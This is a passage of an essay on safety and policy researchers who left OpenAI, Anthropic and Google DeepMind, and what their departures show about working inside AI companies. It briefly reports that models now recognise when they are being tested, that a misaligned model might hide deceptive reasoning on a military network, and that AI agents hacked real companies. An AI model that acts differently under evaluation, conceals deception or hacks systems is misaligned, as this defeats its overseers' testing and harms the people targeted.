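These pressures aren't equal. The companies have far more money to offer, and employees' livelihoods depend on an organization that could cause the harm. But critics usually know less about what happens inside, which makes it easier for them to keep a mistaken belief. The two sides' biases don't simply cancel out, so it would be useful to ask both for predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

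### How to tell the explanations apart

A survey of applicants could show whether people believe the inside-influence argument before they take the job, and it would also measure selection. To separate learning from self-justification, a study would have to survey people after they leave too. Good evidence is still good after an employee leaves, but the need to defend the job should fade.

It would be better to study people who leave for an unrelated reason, such as a partner's new job or an expired visa, than people who resign because they have lost faith in the company, since the latter had already changed their opinion. Suppose those who leave for unrelated reasons rate their company's effect on the world at 80 out of 100 on average while employed and at 60 a year after leaving, while similar colleagues who stayed still say 80. Something about working there was probably keeping their ratings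 high. If ratings fell only among those who went to work for critics of the company, their new colleagues would be a likelier cause than the end of dissonance. If ratings fell just as much among people who left AI altogether, the end of dissonance or the loss of contact with old colleagues would be more plausible.

The questions would have to cover more than the chance of catastrophe. A researcher might put that chance at 20% for years while changing their mind about whether their own work helps, whether the company can be trusted, and whether its competitors can. If Zarkesh is right, people will rate competitors as less trustworthy after joining, even if they learn nothing new about them. Surveying several companies at once would help test this. If staff at Anthropic and OpenAI each came to distrust the other company more after joining, better evidence about which company was more careful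 could hardly explain both changes.

The surveys should also ask for forecasts. In 2023, a survey could have asked Anthropic's staff how likely the company's promise to pause was to last at least three years. The company dropped the promise in February 2026, so an average answer of 90% would have looked badly overconfident, while 40% would have looked quite shrewd. A single question proves little, but 50 such questions about launches, safeguards and resources would show whether employees understand their company better than outsiders do. If employees predicted a competitor's decisions better than their own company's, motivated reasoning would be a plausible explanation.

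Staff would need to trust whoever ran such a survey, because an honest answer could damage a career, so the companies shouldn't run it or see individual replies. Vesting dates would provide another useful comparison, since companies usually set them long in advance. Whoever ran the survey could ask employees the same questions shortly before and after a large block of their shares vests, and again after they have sold them. If their opinions of the company fell only after the sale, it would be hard to attribute the change to anything they had learned about AI.

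## Who has left, and what they said

Nobody has published surveys like these, so the best evidence of how staff came to judge the case for working inside is what they said when they left. The sample is skewed, because most people who change jobs never explain why in public, and those with a grievance have more reason to. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Many of those who left went to rival companies and startups, and only a few have mentioned safety.

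### The founders of Anthropic and other early leavers

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, after more than four years. He was vice president of research and had overseen the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, also left, as did several colleagues who worked on safety, capabilities or both. They founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

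OpenAI announced at the time that the group expected its new project to focus more on research and less on products. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could carry out your own with people you trusted. So he had given up on steering OpenAI from a very senior job, but not on steering AI from inside a company. Few employees could follow his example, because competing at the frontier costs billions of dollars. Doing so also adds another company to the race.

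Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, left in January 2021 to do more theoretical research. He founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and one of its projects became METR, the evaluator that now has staff inside Anthropic.

Google's first public departures in this period concerned AI ethics. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she resigned, and Gebru said she was fired. Two months later, Google fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. Samy Bengio, who had managed their group, resigned in April 2021. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reports that he left to pursue other opportunities. The timing suggests a connection to Gebru's and Mitchell's departures, but the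 reason he gave doesn't confirm one.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made today's models possible, left Google in 2023 after a decade. He was 75 and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which had improved faster than he expected. According to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, he thought the profits from generative AI would overwhelm any incentive to limit its harm, but he also said that Google had acted responsibly. Hinton was a vice president who approved of his employer and still felt he had to leave before he could speak, so raising an alarm from a more junior job is probably harder.

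### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and quit in April 2024. He told Vox he had hoped the company would become more responsible as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He gradually lost trust in its leaders. He later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI might develop.

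Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team that never got its promised computing power, announced their departures within hours of each other in mid-May. Sutskever had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and was its chief scientist, and he had worked there on both capabilities and safety. In a friendly farewell, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. A month later he announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. He gave no safety reason for leaving, but he had voted to remove Sam Altman the previous November, so his farewell may not have expressed all of his views about OpenAI.

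Leike was much more direct. He joined OpenAI in early 2021 because he thought it would be the best place in the world for alignment research. The American Bazaar quotes him as writing, after more than three years there, that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities "until we finally reached a breaking point." Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Later that month he joined Anthropic, where he now leads safety research. He failed to change OpenAI's priorities, but evidently still thought a frontier company was the right place for his work.

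John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August after almost nine years. He wanted to concentrate on alignment and do more technical work himself. He also said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that its leaders were committed to that research. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's account, though the two men had different jobs and relationships with management, and Schulman may also have wanted to part on good terms.

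Gretchen Krueger, an AI policy researcher who left shortly after Leike, had a longer list of complaints. She wanted the company to improve its decision-making, accountability and transparency, and to do more about its effects on inequality, rights and the environment. Kokotajlo told Fortune that by August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He said those who left hadn't coordinated their departures, and described people giving up one at a time.

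### The price of criticizing OpenAI

Kokotajlo could speak to reporters because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Vox revealed in May 2024 that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose equity that had already vested.

For Kokotajlo, that meant about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's wealth. When he refused, he believed he was giving up the right to it.

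Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless it had made the same promise to them. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter asking AI companies not to use such agreements to suppress warnings about risk.

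The non-disparagement terms make earlier departures from OpenAI hard to interpret. A researcher who left quietly in 2022 might have had no complaint, or might have had a serious one and kept quiet for financial reasons. Friendly statements are little better as evidence, because someone who has promised not to criticize a company can still praise it. Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements for a time, so its relatively clean record in those years deserves some of the same suspicion.

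### Leaving to work independently

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024 after six years at the company. OpenAI disbanded his team at the same time. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, he hadn't had time for some important research, and he found it hard to be impartial about an industry while working in it. He planned to start or join a nonprofit for policy research and advocacy, and has since founded one that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

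Brundage could decide to leave OpenAI without thinking his time there had been wasted. Companies and governments give more weight to advice about regulation when it comes from someone the regulated company doesn't pay. In the net-effect formula, his best outside job had become more valuable, but leaving also meant giving up access to unreleased models, which only insiders had in 2024.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left the following month after four years, but announced it only in January 2025. He called a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that no lab knew how to align such a system, and that a faster race made it less likely that anyone would find out in time. He added that a lab that wanted to be responsible would still face pressure from others that cut corners. His complaint was about the whole industry, so moving to another lab would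 not have resolved it. He went on to write about AI independently.

Two departures in 2025 concerned what researchers could publish. Nicholas Carlini moved to Anthropic in March after seven years at Google. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September. According to The American Bazaar, he complained internally that the company had become more reluctant to release research critical of AI.

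### Mrinank Sharma and Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma worked at Anthropic from August 2023 until 9 February 2026 and led its safeguards research team. *Why I Left Anthropic* reprints his resignation letter, which more than a million people saw within hours. He hadn't expected so much attention.

Newspapers focused on Sharma's statement that the world was in peril, but his resignation letter also contains some of the best testimony from anyone who has left that safety work inside a company can succeed. He wrote that he had achieved what he came to do. He had helped explain why models flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, got those defences into Anthropic's products, and written one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He was especially proud of his recent work to make the company more transparent to its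 own staff.

But he also wrote of constant pressure at the company "to set aside what matters most." In a footnote, he refers to two internal documents in which he had explained this further, and says he would like to share them but is bound by confidentiality agreements. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he meant launch timing, staffing or something more serious.

His reasons for leaving went well beyond AI. He was worried about a series of connected crises, and he wanted to write, help people through coaching and group work, and perhaps study for a poetry degree. He did not join a critic of the companies or tell his colleagues to leave. Counting him among the researchers who quit because they had failed to influence Anthropic overlooks most of his letter.

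### Who left Google DeepMind in 2026

Madison Mills of Axios wrote in September 2026 that other researchers, "particularly from Google," had resigned over safety, presumably after their stock vested. Her sentence links to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), but that article covers two moves it calls lab-to-lab defections. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind modern language models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic. Neither man gave a safety reason in the article, which notes that top researchers also consider money, computing power, the company's prospects and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. A commentator in Fortune (2026) guessed that one person who left that month had gone to Anthropic for better scientific opportunities.

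Other people did leave Google over ethics or safety that year. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) records the public resignation in July of Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had been at the company since at least March 2024. Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is the most detailed account published by anyone who has left of trying to change a company's decision from inside.

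Turner began his campaign in January 2026, after federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department responsible. He soon turned to a possible deal that would let the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful purpose, because he feared those purposes would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He thought Google could easily withstand losing 100 ordinary engineers, but not a few people who were hard to replace, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

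About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal. Turner also persuaded Dean and several others to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon was threatening for refusing similar terms. The New York Times later reported that the signatures had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. By that measure, the campaign had a temporary effect.

Turner also spent his holiday writing a 25-page proposal for contracts that Google could accept. It included limits on autonomous targeting and on profiling people, and a review body that could delay a contract by up to 10 days. Managers could override the body, but would have to disclose the override to all AI staff in a yearly report. When he sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff. Their subordinates liked the proposal but told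 him to expect no answer for months, and as far as he knows, nobody ever evaluated it. In late April, Google signed a deal with no binding limits on weapons or surveillance, which Turner heard about from a chat group at 11:45 p.m.

Turner concluded that people should "stop telling ourselves that a seat at the table works." He saw no reason to expect more in the future from senior insiders who had signed a pledge but could not get one binding clause when their own red line was at stake. He knew of one other person who had left over the deal, a director of Android security. Dean left Google some weeks after Turner's essay appeared, but did not publicly connect his departure to the deal.

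This is strong evidence against one kind of steering, but Turner was a research scientist lobbying outside his job over a US military contract that his chief executive wanted to sign. A safety team that asks for another week of testing has an easier task. Turner himself reports that Google dropped its bid for a drone contract after an ethics review, and that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. But he does connect his case to catastrophic risk, arguing that a misaligned model on an isolated military network would be hard to catch if nobody there was trained to read its reasoning for signs of deception.

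He gave up a well-paid job, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and was unemployed when he wrote. He might not have stayed long even without the deal, since by February he already suspected he could do better safety work elsewhere.

Two more members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety staff left that summer, apparently without a comparable dispute. Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer, left in July and explained why in a post on 14 September. He wrote that AI could kill everyone and that "we might be running out of time to avoid this outcome" (quoted in Daily Maverick's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’*, 2026). He wanted companies to be more open and to agree on a slower pace. He remained hopeful that AI could be safe, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *又一位研究员发布离职警告* (2026). He now works at BlueDot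 Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety.

Josh Engels had worked on the later stages of training and on what MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)* calls alignment stress testing. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that he joined METR in late August after turning down Anthropic and OpenAI. His friends were surprised because he had enjoyed his old job. At METR he planned to study where misalignment comes from and test whether the industry's safeguards were good enough.

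### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in a post that had over 115 million views by the following evening. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, and was not a safety researcher.

He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Mills's figure of four months covers only his time at Anthropic. Huamani's figure of three years of research "at both Anthropic and OpenAI" covers both jobs, and he spent most of that time at OpenAI.

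Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself and of acting irresponsibly. He thought people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. He told Mills that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. Coxon's own work had helped keep Anthropic at the front, and his criticism challenges the argument that a careful company should stay there.

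He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and his account contains no proof that it broke its own safety rules. He feared what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He said models were also becoming harder to monitor, since they now routinely recognized when researchers were testing them and reasoned about it.

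Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four, so he kept none. Nolan reported that the company was then preparing to list its shares, perhaps at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up its value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which might benefit if Anthropic lost customers or recruits, but he also called OpenAI the less thoughtful of the two companies, which someone trying to raise the price of those shares would be unlikely to do.

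Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly supported parts of what he said. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to work on holding AI companies accountable, explained that decision the same month.

### After September

Robert O'Callahan quit Google DeepMind in late September. His team was designing chips that would make AI much faster and cheaper to run, and he no longer thought that was good for people. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), relays a Business Insider report on his resignation letter. He wrote that a follower of Jesus shouldn't close his eyes to the effects of his work. He also wrote that he liked his colleagues and had loved being well paid to solve interesting problems.

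In *AI And Jesus In Late 2025*, O'Callahan (2025) wrote that he worked for Google DeepMind and believed AI would most likely be disastrous for humanity. He had just spent three weeks visiting the company's offices, partly to make colleagues think about unemployment and extinction, and partly to test his own views. He left ten months later. Of those who left, he is closest to Bernard Williams's George, because he objected to doing the work himself.

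David Robinson, whose job at OpenAI was to tell the public about safety, resigned in October. He had been there for three and a half years and had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken, that its rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that a new rule would not be enough to fix this. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his proposal that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

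OpenAI's method is to release a system, watch for problems and then improve the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He also argued that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson had overseen a dozen safety reports and still thought the company was launching its systems the wrong way, which is a difficulty for anyone who sees such reports as a form of influence.

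Bot Mutiny also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals have no known connection with Robinson's resignation.

### The departures compared

The table lists the main departures by date. The last column shows whether each person still accepted the argument for working inside an AI company, as far as their statements and next job indicate.

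| Who and when | Company and work | Time there | Main reason given | Next | Argument for working inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, from December 2020 | OpenAI, both | Over 4 years (Dario Amodei) | A different vision | Founded Anthropic | Kept it, changed company |
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Google, capability | 10 years | To speak freely; age | Public warnings | Left it open |
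| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | OpenAI, safety | About 2 years | Lost trust in leaders | Forecasting nonprofit | Rejected it for OpenAI |
| Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | OpenAI, both | Over 8 years | A personal project | Founded Safe Superintelligence | Kept it, changed company |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI, safety | Over 3 years | The company's priorities | Anthropic | Kept it, changed company |
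| John Schulman, August 2024 | OpenAI, both | Almost 9 years | More alignment work | Anthropic | Kept it, changed company |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | OpenAI, safety policy | 6 years | Independence; time for research | Audit nonprofit | Left it open |
| Steven Adler, November 2024 | OpenAI, safety | 4 years | The race to AGI | Independent writing | Left it open |
| Nicholas Carlini, March 2025 | Google DeepMind, security research | 7 years | Limits on publishing | Anthropic | Kept it, changed company |
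| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic, safety | 2½ years | Goals achieved; pressure on values | Writing and poetry | Left it open |
| Alex Turner, announced July 2026 | Google DeepMind, safety | At least 2 years | Pentagon deal | Unemployed | Rejected it |
| Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, June 2026 | Google DeepMind, capability | Not stated | No safety reason | OpenAI; Anthropic | Not at issue |
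| Bilal Chughtai, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, safety | Not stated | Time running out | BlueDot Impact | Left it open |
| Josh Engels, August 2026 | Google DeepMind, safety | Not stated | The high stakes | METR | Left it open |
| Shaya Zarkesh, about August 2026 | Anthropic, capability | Almost 2 years | Doubted that Anthropic helps the world | Not stated | Left it open |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic, capability | 4 months | Both companies' race | Not stated | Rejected it |
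| Benton, explained September 2026 | Anthropic, safety | Not stated | To hold companies accountable | Accountability work | Left it open |
| Robert O'Callahan, September 2026 | Google DeepMind, capability | At least 10 months | AI moving too fast; faith | Not stated | Left it open |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | OpenAI, safety | 3½ years | A broken culture | Not stated | Left it open |

Until March 2025, people who were unhappy with one AI company often joined or founded another. None of the people who left in 2026 citing safety or ethics is known to have done so, and Engels and Turner both turned down approaches from other labs. The complaints had also changed. Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities, so a company with better ones could satisfy him. Adler, Chughtai and Coxon objected to the race, which they would have found at any frontier company. Nonprofits such as METR also offered more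 to a researcher leaving in 2026 than they could have in 2021.

Publicity may explain part of this shift. A safety researcher who moves quietly from Google to Anthropic makes little news, while one who quits the industry and warns of extinction may reach millions of people. Many others may have recently changed companies, as Leike and Carlini did, without any press coverage.

Fewer departing researchers have rejected the "influence from inside" argument outright than you would expect from the headlines. Turner says that influence from inside failed, and Coxon rejects Anthropic's reasoning for staying in the race. Kokotajlo gave up on OpenAI in particular. Leike and Amodei also lost arguments at OpenAI, but both went on to try influence from inside again at Anthropic. Most of the others criticized a company or the industry without advising every safety researcher to leave.

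They also addressed different parts of the inside-influence argument. Turner's experience is evidence about steering, and Hinton's and Brundage's is evidence about how freely an insider can speak. Coxon and Zarkesh came to doubt that keeping Anthropic ahead makes the world safer. Sharma's work on defences against bioterrorism supports the claim that safety researchers can do useful technical work at a company, though he found it hard to live by his values there.

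Most of the safety staff whose length of service is known stayed two to seven years, long enough at most companies for some equity to vest. Only Kokotajlo and Coxon are known to have put a specific equity stake at risk by the way they left. Kokotajlo refused to sign away his right to criticize OpenAI, and the company later dropped its threat to his equity. Coxon permanently lost all unvested Anthropic shares.

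## What departures show about those who stay

People who tried to influence an AI company from inside and gave up seem well placed to say whether it can be done, but so do their former colleagues who are still trying, and who greatly outnumber them. Resignations make news, so critics can name a dozen researchers who quit over safety or ethics. Supporters have no matching list of people who thought about quitting and decided that the job was worth it, because people don't announce a decision to stay.

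### Why resignations are hard to interpret

A dozen departures mean little without a total to compare them with. Parmy Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four companies in 2026, but no company publishes how many people have worked on its safety teams since 2020, how many left, or why.

Silence also doesn't show that people are content. Employees with unvested shares have a reason to stay, and those who signed non-disparagement agreements had a reason to leave quietly.

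People who speak out when they leave have their own conduct to justify. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, says such announcements are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving, or for a startup they are about to launch or join. That doesn't fit Jacob Coxon very well, because Stanciuc reports that he said he was leaving the industry altogether. But he had spent three years making models more capable, so he also had conduct to justify.

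A resignation may also be a judgement on one employer. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities and then went on to do the same kind of work at Anthropic, so his departure counts against OpenAI but is little evidence against the inside-influence argument.

One departure can also prompt others. George Kenney, an American diplomat, resigned publicly in the early 1990s, and three other diplomats in their thirties soon did the same (The Intercept, 2017). If Kenney's example made it easier for the others to resign, the four resignations aren't independent judgements of American policy. The people who left Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 had all just watched AI agents hack real companies, so their departures may partly reflect one shared shock rather than several separate judgements.

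### Officials who resigned in protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), the political scientist Edward Weisband and the lawyer Thomas Franck studied twentieth-century officials who resigned in the United States and Britain. They counted officials as protesters if their criticism of the government was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" and came between six months before they resigned and two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, gives the main results.

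| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resigners who protested | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

British officials who resigned were about six times as likely to protest as their American counterparts. Like James Thomson, Weisband and Franck thought the main difference was that British ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament, where they can still speak publicly and may later return to office. So the number of protests may depend more on what officials lose by protesting than on how many of them disagree.

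The American figures are also based on very few people. Only 11.8% of the protesters returned to government in any role. That figure and the 3% could both come from a group of as few as 34 protesters, one of whom regained an equal post.

Leading AI researchers are closer to the British position. Leike criticized OpenAI by name and joined Anthropic the same month. A less famous researcher might have more trouble finding a new job, and a new job doesn't replace the shares someone gives up by leaving early.

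Shapiro, who disliked the book, objected that motives can't be inferred from such statistics. A quiet resigner may have left on principle or because he was tired of Washington. A protester may not have held a later job because the administration changed or because he no longer wanted one. Shapiro also thought that protesters often crave public approval, while people who leave quietly may be more willing to admit that the other side has a point.

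His best example is Thomas Jefferson, who left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 without attacking the president. By Weisband and Franck's definition, he resigned quietly. But he had been encouraging James Madison to attack the administration's policy in print, and the two helped found the party that later defeated it. Dario Amodei's departure from OpenAI would probably count as quiet too, though he went on to found its main rival.

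Some departures from AI companies are hard to classify. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter was public and signed, but unclear. Landymore called it cryptic and "painfully devoid of specifics".

### How much a quiet year proves

Whether a lack of public resignations is reassuring depends on how often disillusioned employees resign and say why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 50 safety researchers, and either 5 or 25 of them have stopped believing that their work there reduces the risk. An outsider initially considers the two equally likely. Over the next year, at most one of the researchers resigns and publicly explains that the argument for working inside has failed.

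If each disillusioned researcher has only a 1% chance of resigning publicly within the year, the chance of seeing at most one public resignation is 99.9% with 5 disillusioned researchers and 97.4% with 25. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the probability that 25 are disillusioned is then 97.4 / (97.4 + 99.9), or about 49%. The outsider started at 50%, so they have learned almost nothing from a year with so few resignations.

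| Chance that a disillusioned researcher resigns and says why | Chance of a quiet year if 5 are disillusioned | Chance of a quiet year if 25 are | Probability that 25 are, after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9% | 97% | 49% |
| 5% | 98% | 64% | 40% |
| 20% | 74% | 3% | 4% |

But if the chance is 20%, a year without departures is strong evidence that most of the team still believes in the work.

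Nobody knows what share of disillusioned researchers at any AI company leave and protest each year. If a quarter left each year and protested as rarely as the American officials did, the share would be about 2%. At the British officials' rate, it would be about 13%. Both estimates are probably a little low, because some of the officials had no complaint when they resigned.

Critics should be equally careful about treating the larger number of public resignations in 2026 as evidence of growing disillusionment. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer make departing staff promise silence, and nonprofits such as METR now offer them good jobs. Suppose these changes raised each disillusioned researcher's chance of resigning publicly in a given year from 1% to 20%. A team with 5 such researchers would go from about one public resignation every 20 years to about one a year, even though nobody on it had changed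 their mind.

Departing employees' accounts are more useful than the number of departures. Alex Turner's account of how Google handled his proposal for military contracts is evidence about whether employees can influence the company from inside, regardless of how many others resigned that year.

### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Several of Coxon's former colleagues responded publicly to his resignation, so his views can be compared with those of people who stayed. By the next morning, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had written that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem.

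Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also replied, speaking only for himself. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. He said developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible ones. He also said that current methods can nudge a model towards better behavior but none can reliably align it, and that many people at AI companies desperately want to slow down.

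*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that two members of OpenAI's safety staff also wrote that the labs should slow down.

These replies are good evidence that at least some senior safety staff have not talked themselves out of believing in the danger. Weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Hubinger wrote that the company has no plan for dealing with its product's biggest hazard. That would be an odd way to market the company to investors, though Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people took the post for fear marketing or a blunder.

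If Marks is right that more senior staff are more worried about AI, that also counts against the idea that money influences staff mainly by making them less afraid, since senior staff presumably own the most shares. But his remark is only one person's impression, and a simpler explanation could be that the people most worried about AI joined Anthropic earliest and rose furthest.

The replies leave open whether staying reduces the danger. If, as Hubinger admits, Anthropic has no plan and isn't on track to find one, it may need more safety researchers, or the ones it has may be failing. The admission also doesn't contradict the belief that a worried employee has the most reason to protect, which is that their own work helps.

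Marks says he stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction, or something equally bad, less likely. That doesn't require him to change any of Anthropic's decisions. He describes the industry's plan, to the extent it has one, as making AIs good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models. Someone who expects the companies to try this whether or not they have help has a reason to help it go well. Joe Rogero would reply that the research gives the companies an excuse to try.

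Hubinger's reply gives less of a reason, beyond his view that Anthropic is trying its best. He had earlier described part of his job on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as evhub, and that part sounds more like steering the company. His team, Alignment Stress-Testing, was responsible for finding places where Anthropic might be making a mistake about safety, and he asked readers for suggestions. He said they could suggest that Anthropic shut down, but that he had already heard that suggestion. He also warned that he probably wouldn't answer, to avoid revealing anything private, so a reader whose suggestion changed the company's mind might never have found out.

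Coxon worked on capabilities, while Hubinger and Marks work on safety. Stanciuc sees Coxon and Hubinger as having reached opposite verdicts on the argument that Anthropic has to keep going because a worse company would take its place, but their different jobs make the contrast less sharp. 80,000 Hours generally advises worried people to avoid jobs like Coxon's and recommends jobs like Hubinger's and Marks's, so all three could have been following its advice. Coxon's leaving is therefore weak evidence that the other two should leave, and their staying doesn't show that he should have stayed.

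Nolan describes Coxon's post as urging other employees to follow his lead, but in the passage she quotes, he asks them whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they could do without quitting. Marks had already called for different conditions in July, when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team and published his reasons that same month. Any count of the insiders who agreed with Coxon and stayed would need a date.

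### How much attention Coxon drew, and why

By September 13, Coxon's post had 169 million views. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Leike's 2024 post about OpenAI and about 1 million for Sharma's letter. Leike and Sharma had both led safety teams, while Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. In these three cases, attention didn't depend on seniority or on how much the person had seen of the company's safety work.

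Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry for other reasons. Several polling organizations found that opinion on data centers, which house AI companies' computers, shifted from evenly divided to mostly hostile in February and March 2026. By September, more than 70% of Americans opposed having one built nearby. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes nationwide protests against data centers in July. People who already resented AI companies over electricity bills were receptive to the claim that the companies were also reckless.

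Lichtenberg also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 169 million views don't make Coxon any more likely to be right than Sharma was.

Axios and paddo give more credit to the people who stayed. In paddo's view, colleagues had stayed silent after previous resignations, but this time they confirmed what Coxon had said. Skeptics pointed to good publicity, since The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. These causes are hard to separate because everything happened so fast. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

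If the endorsements did matter, Coxon's departure and the support of colleagues who stayed reinforced each other. The political scientist Ian Bremmer dismissed Coxon as a newcomer, wondering in a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) how Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Nobody could say that about Hubinger, but Hubinger's views had never drawn so much attention before Coxon quit.

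Something similar happened during Watergate. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next in line, Robert Bork, opposed the order too, but he carried it out and stayed. He told Congress that if he had resigned, most of the department's senior officials would probably have followed and left it crippled. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had advised him to stay if he fired Cox.

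Shapiro credits the two who left with helping to force Nixon to hand over his tapes, and Bork with keeping the investigation running and appointing a new prosecutor. Both choices did some good, and each did more because someone else had made the other. But Bork also did the thing he objected to, as critics say insiders always end up doing.

Coxon's warning carried weight because he had worked at two frontier companies. Rogero and Holly Elmore had made much the same case from outside, but to far smaller audiences. Supporters of working inside can therefore also argue that people need to have worked at these companies to have a former insider's credibility. But that is a poor reason to take a job there. Coxon did three years of capability work before he resigned, he can't resign from the industry in protest a second time, and nobody could have predicted that he would be heard when Sharma mostly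 wasn't.

### What changed, and what was already changing

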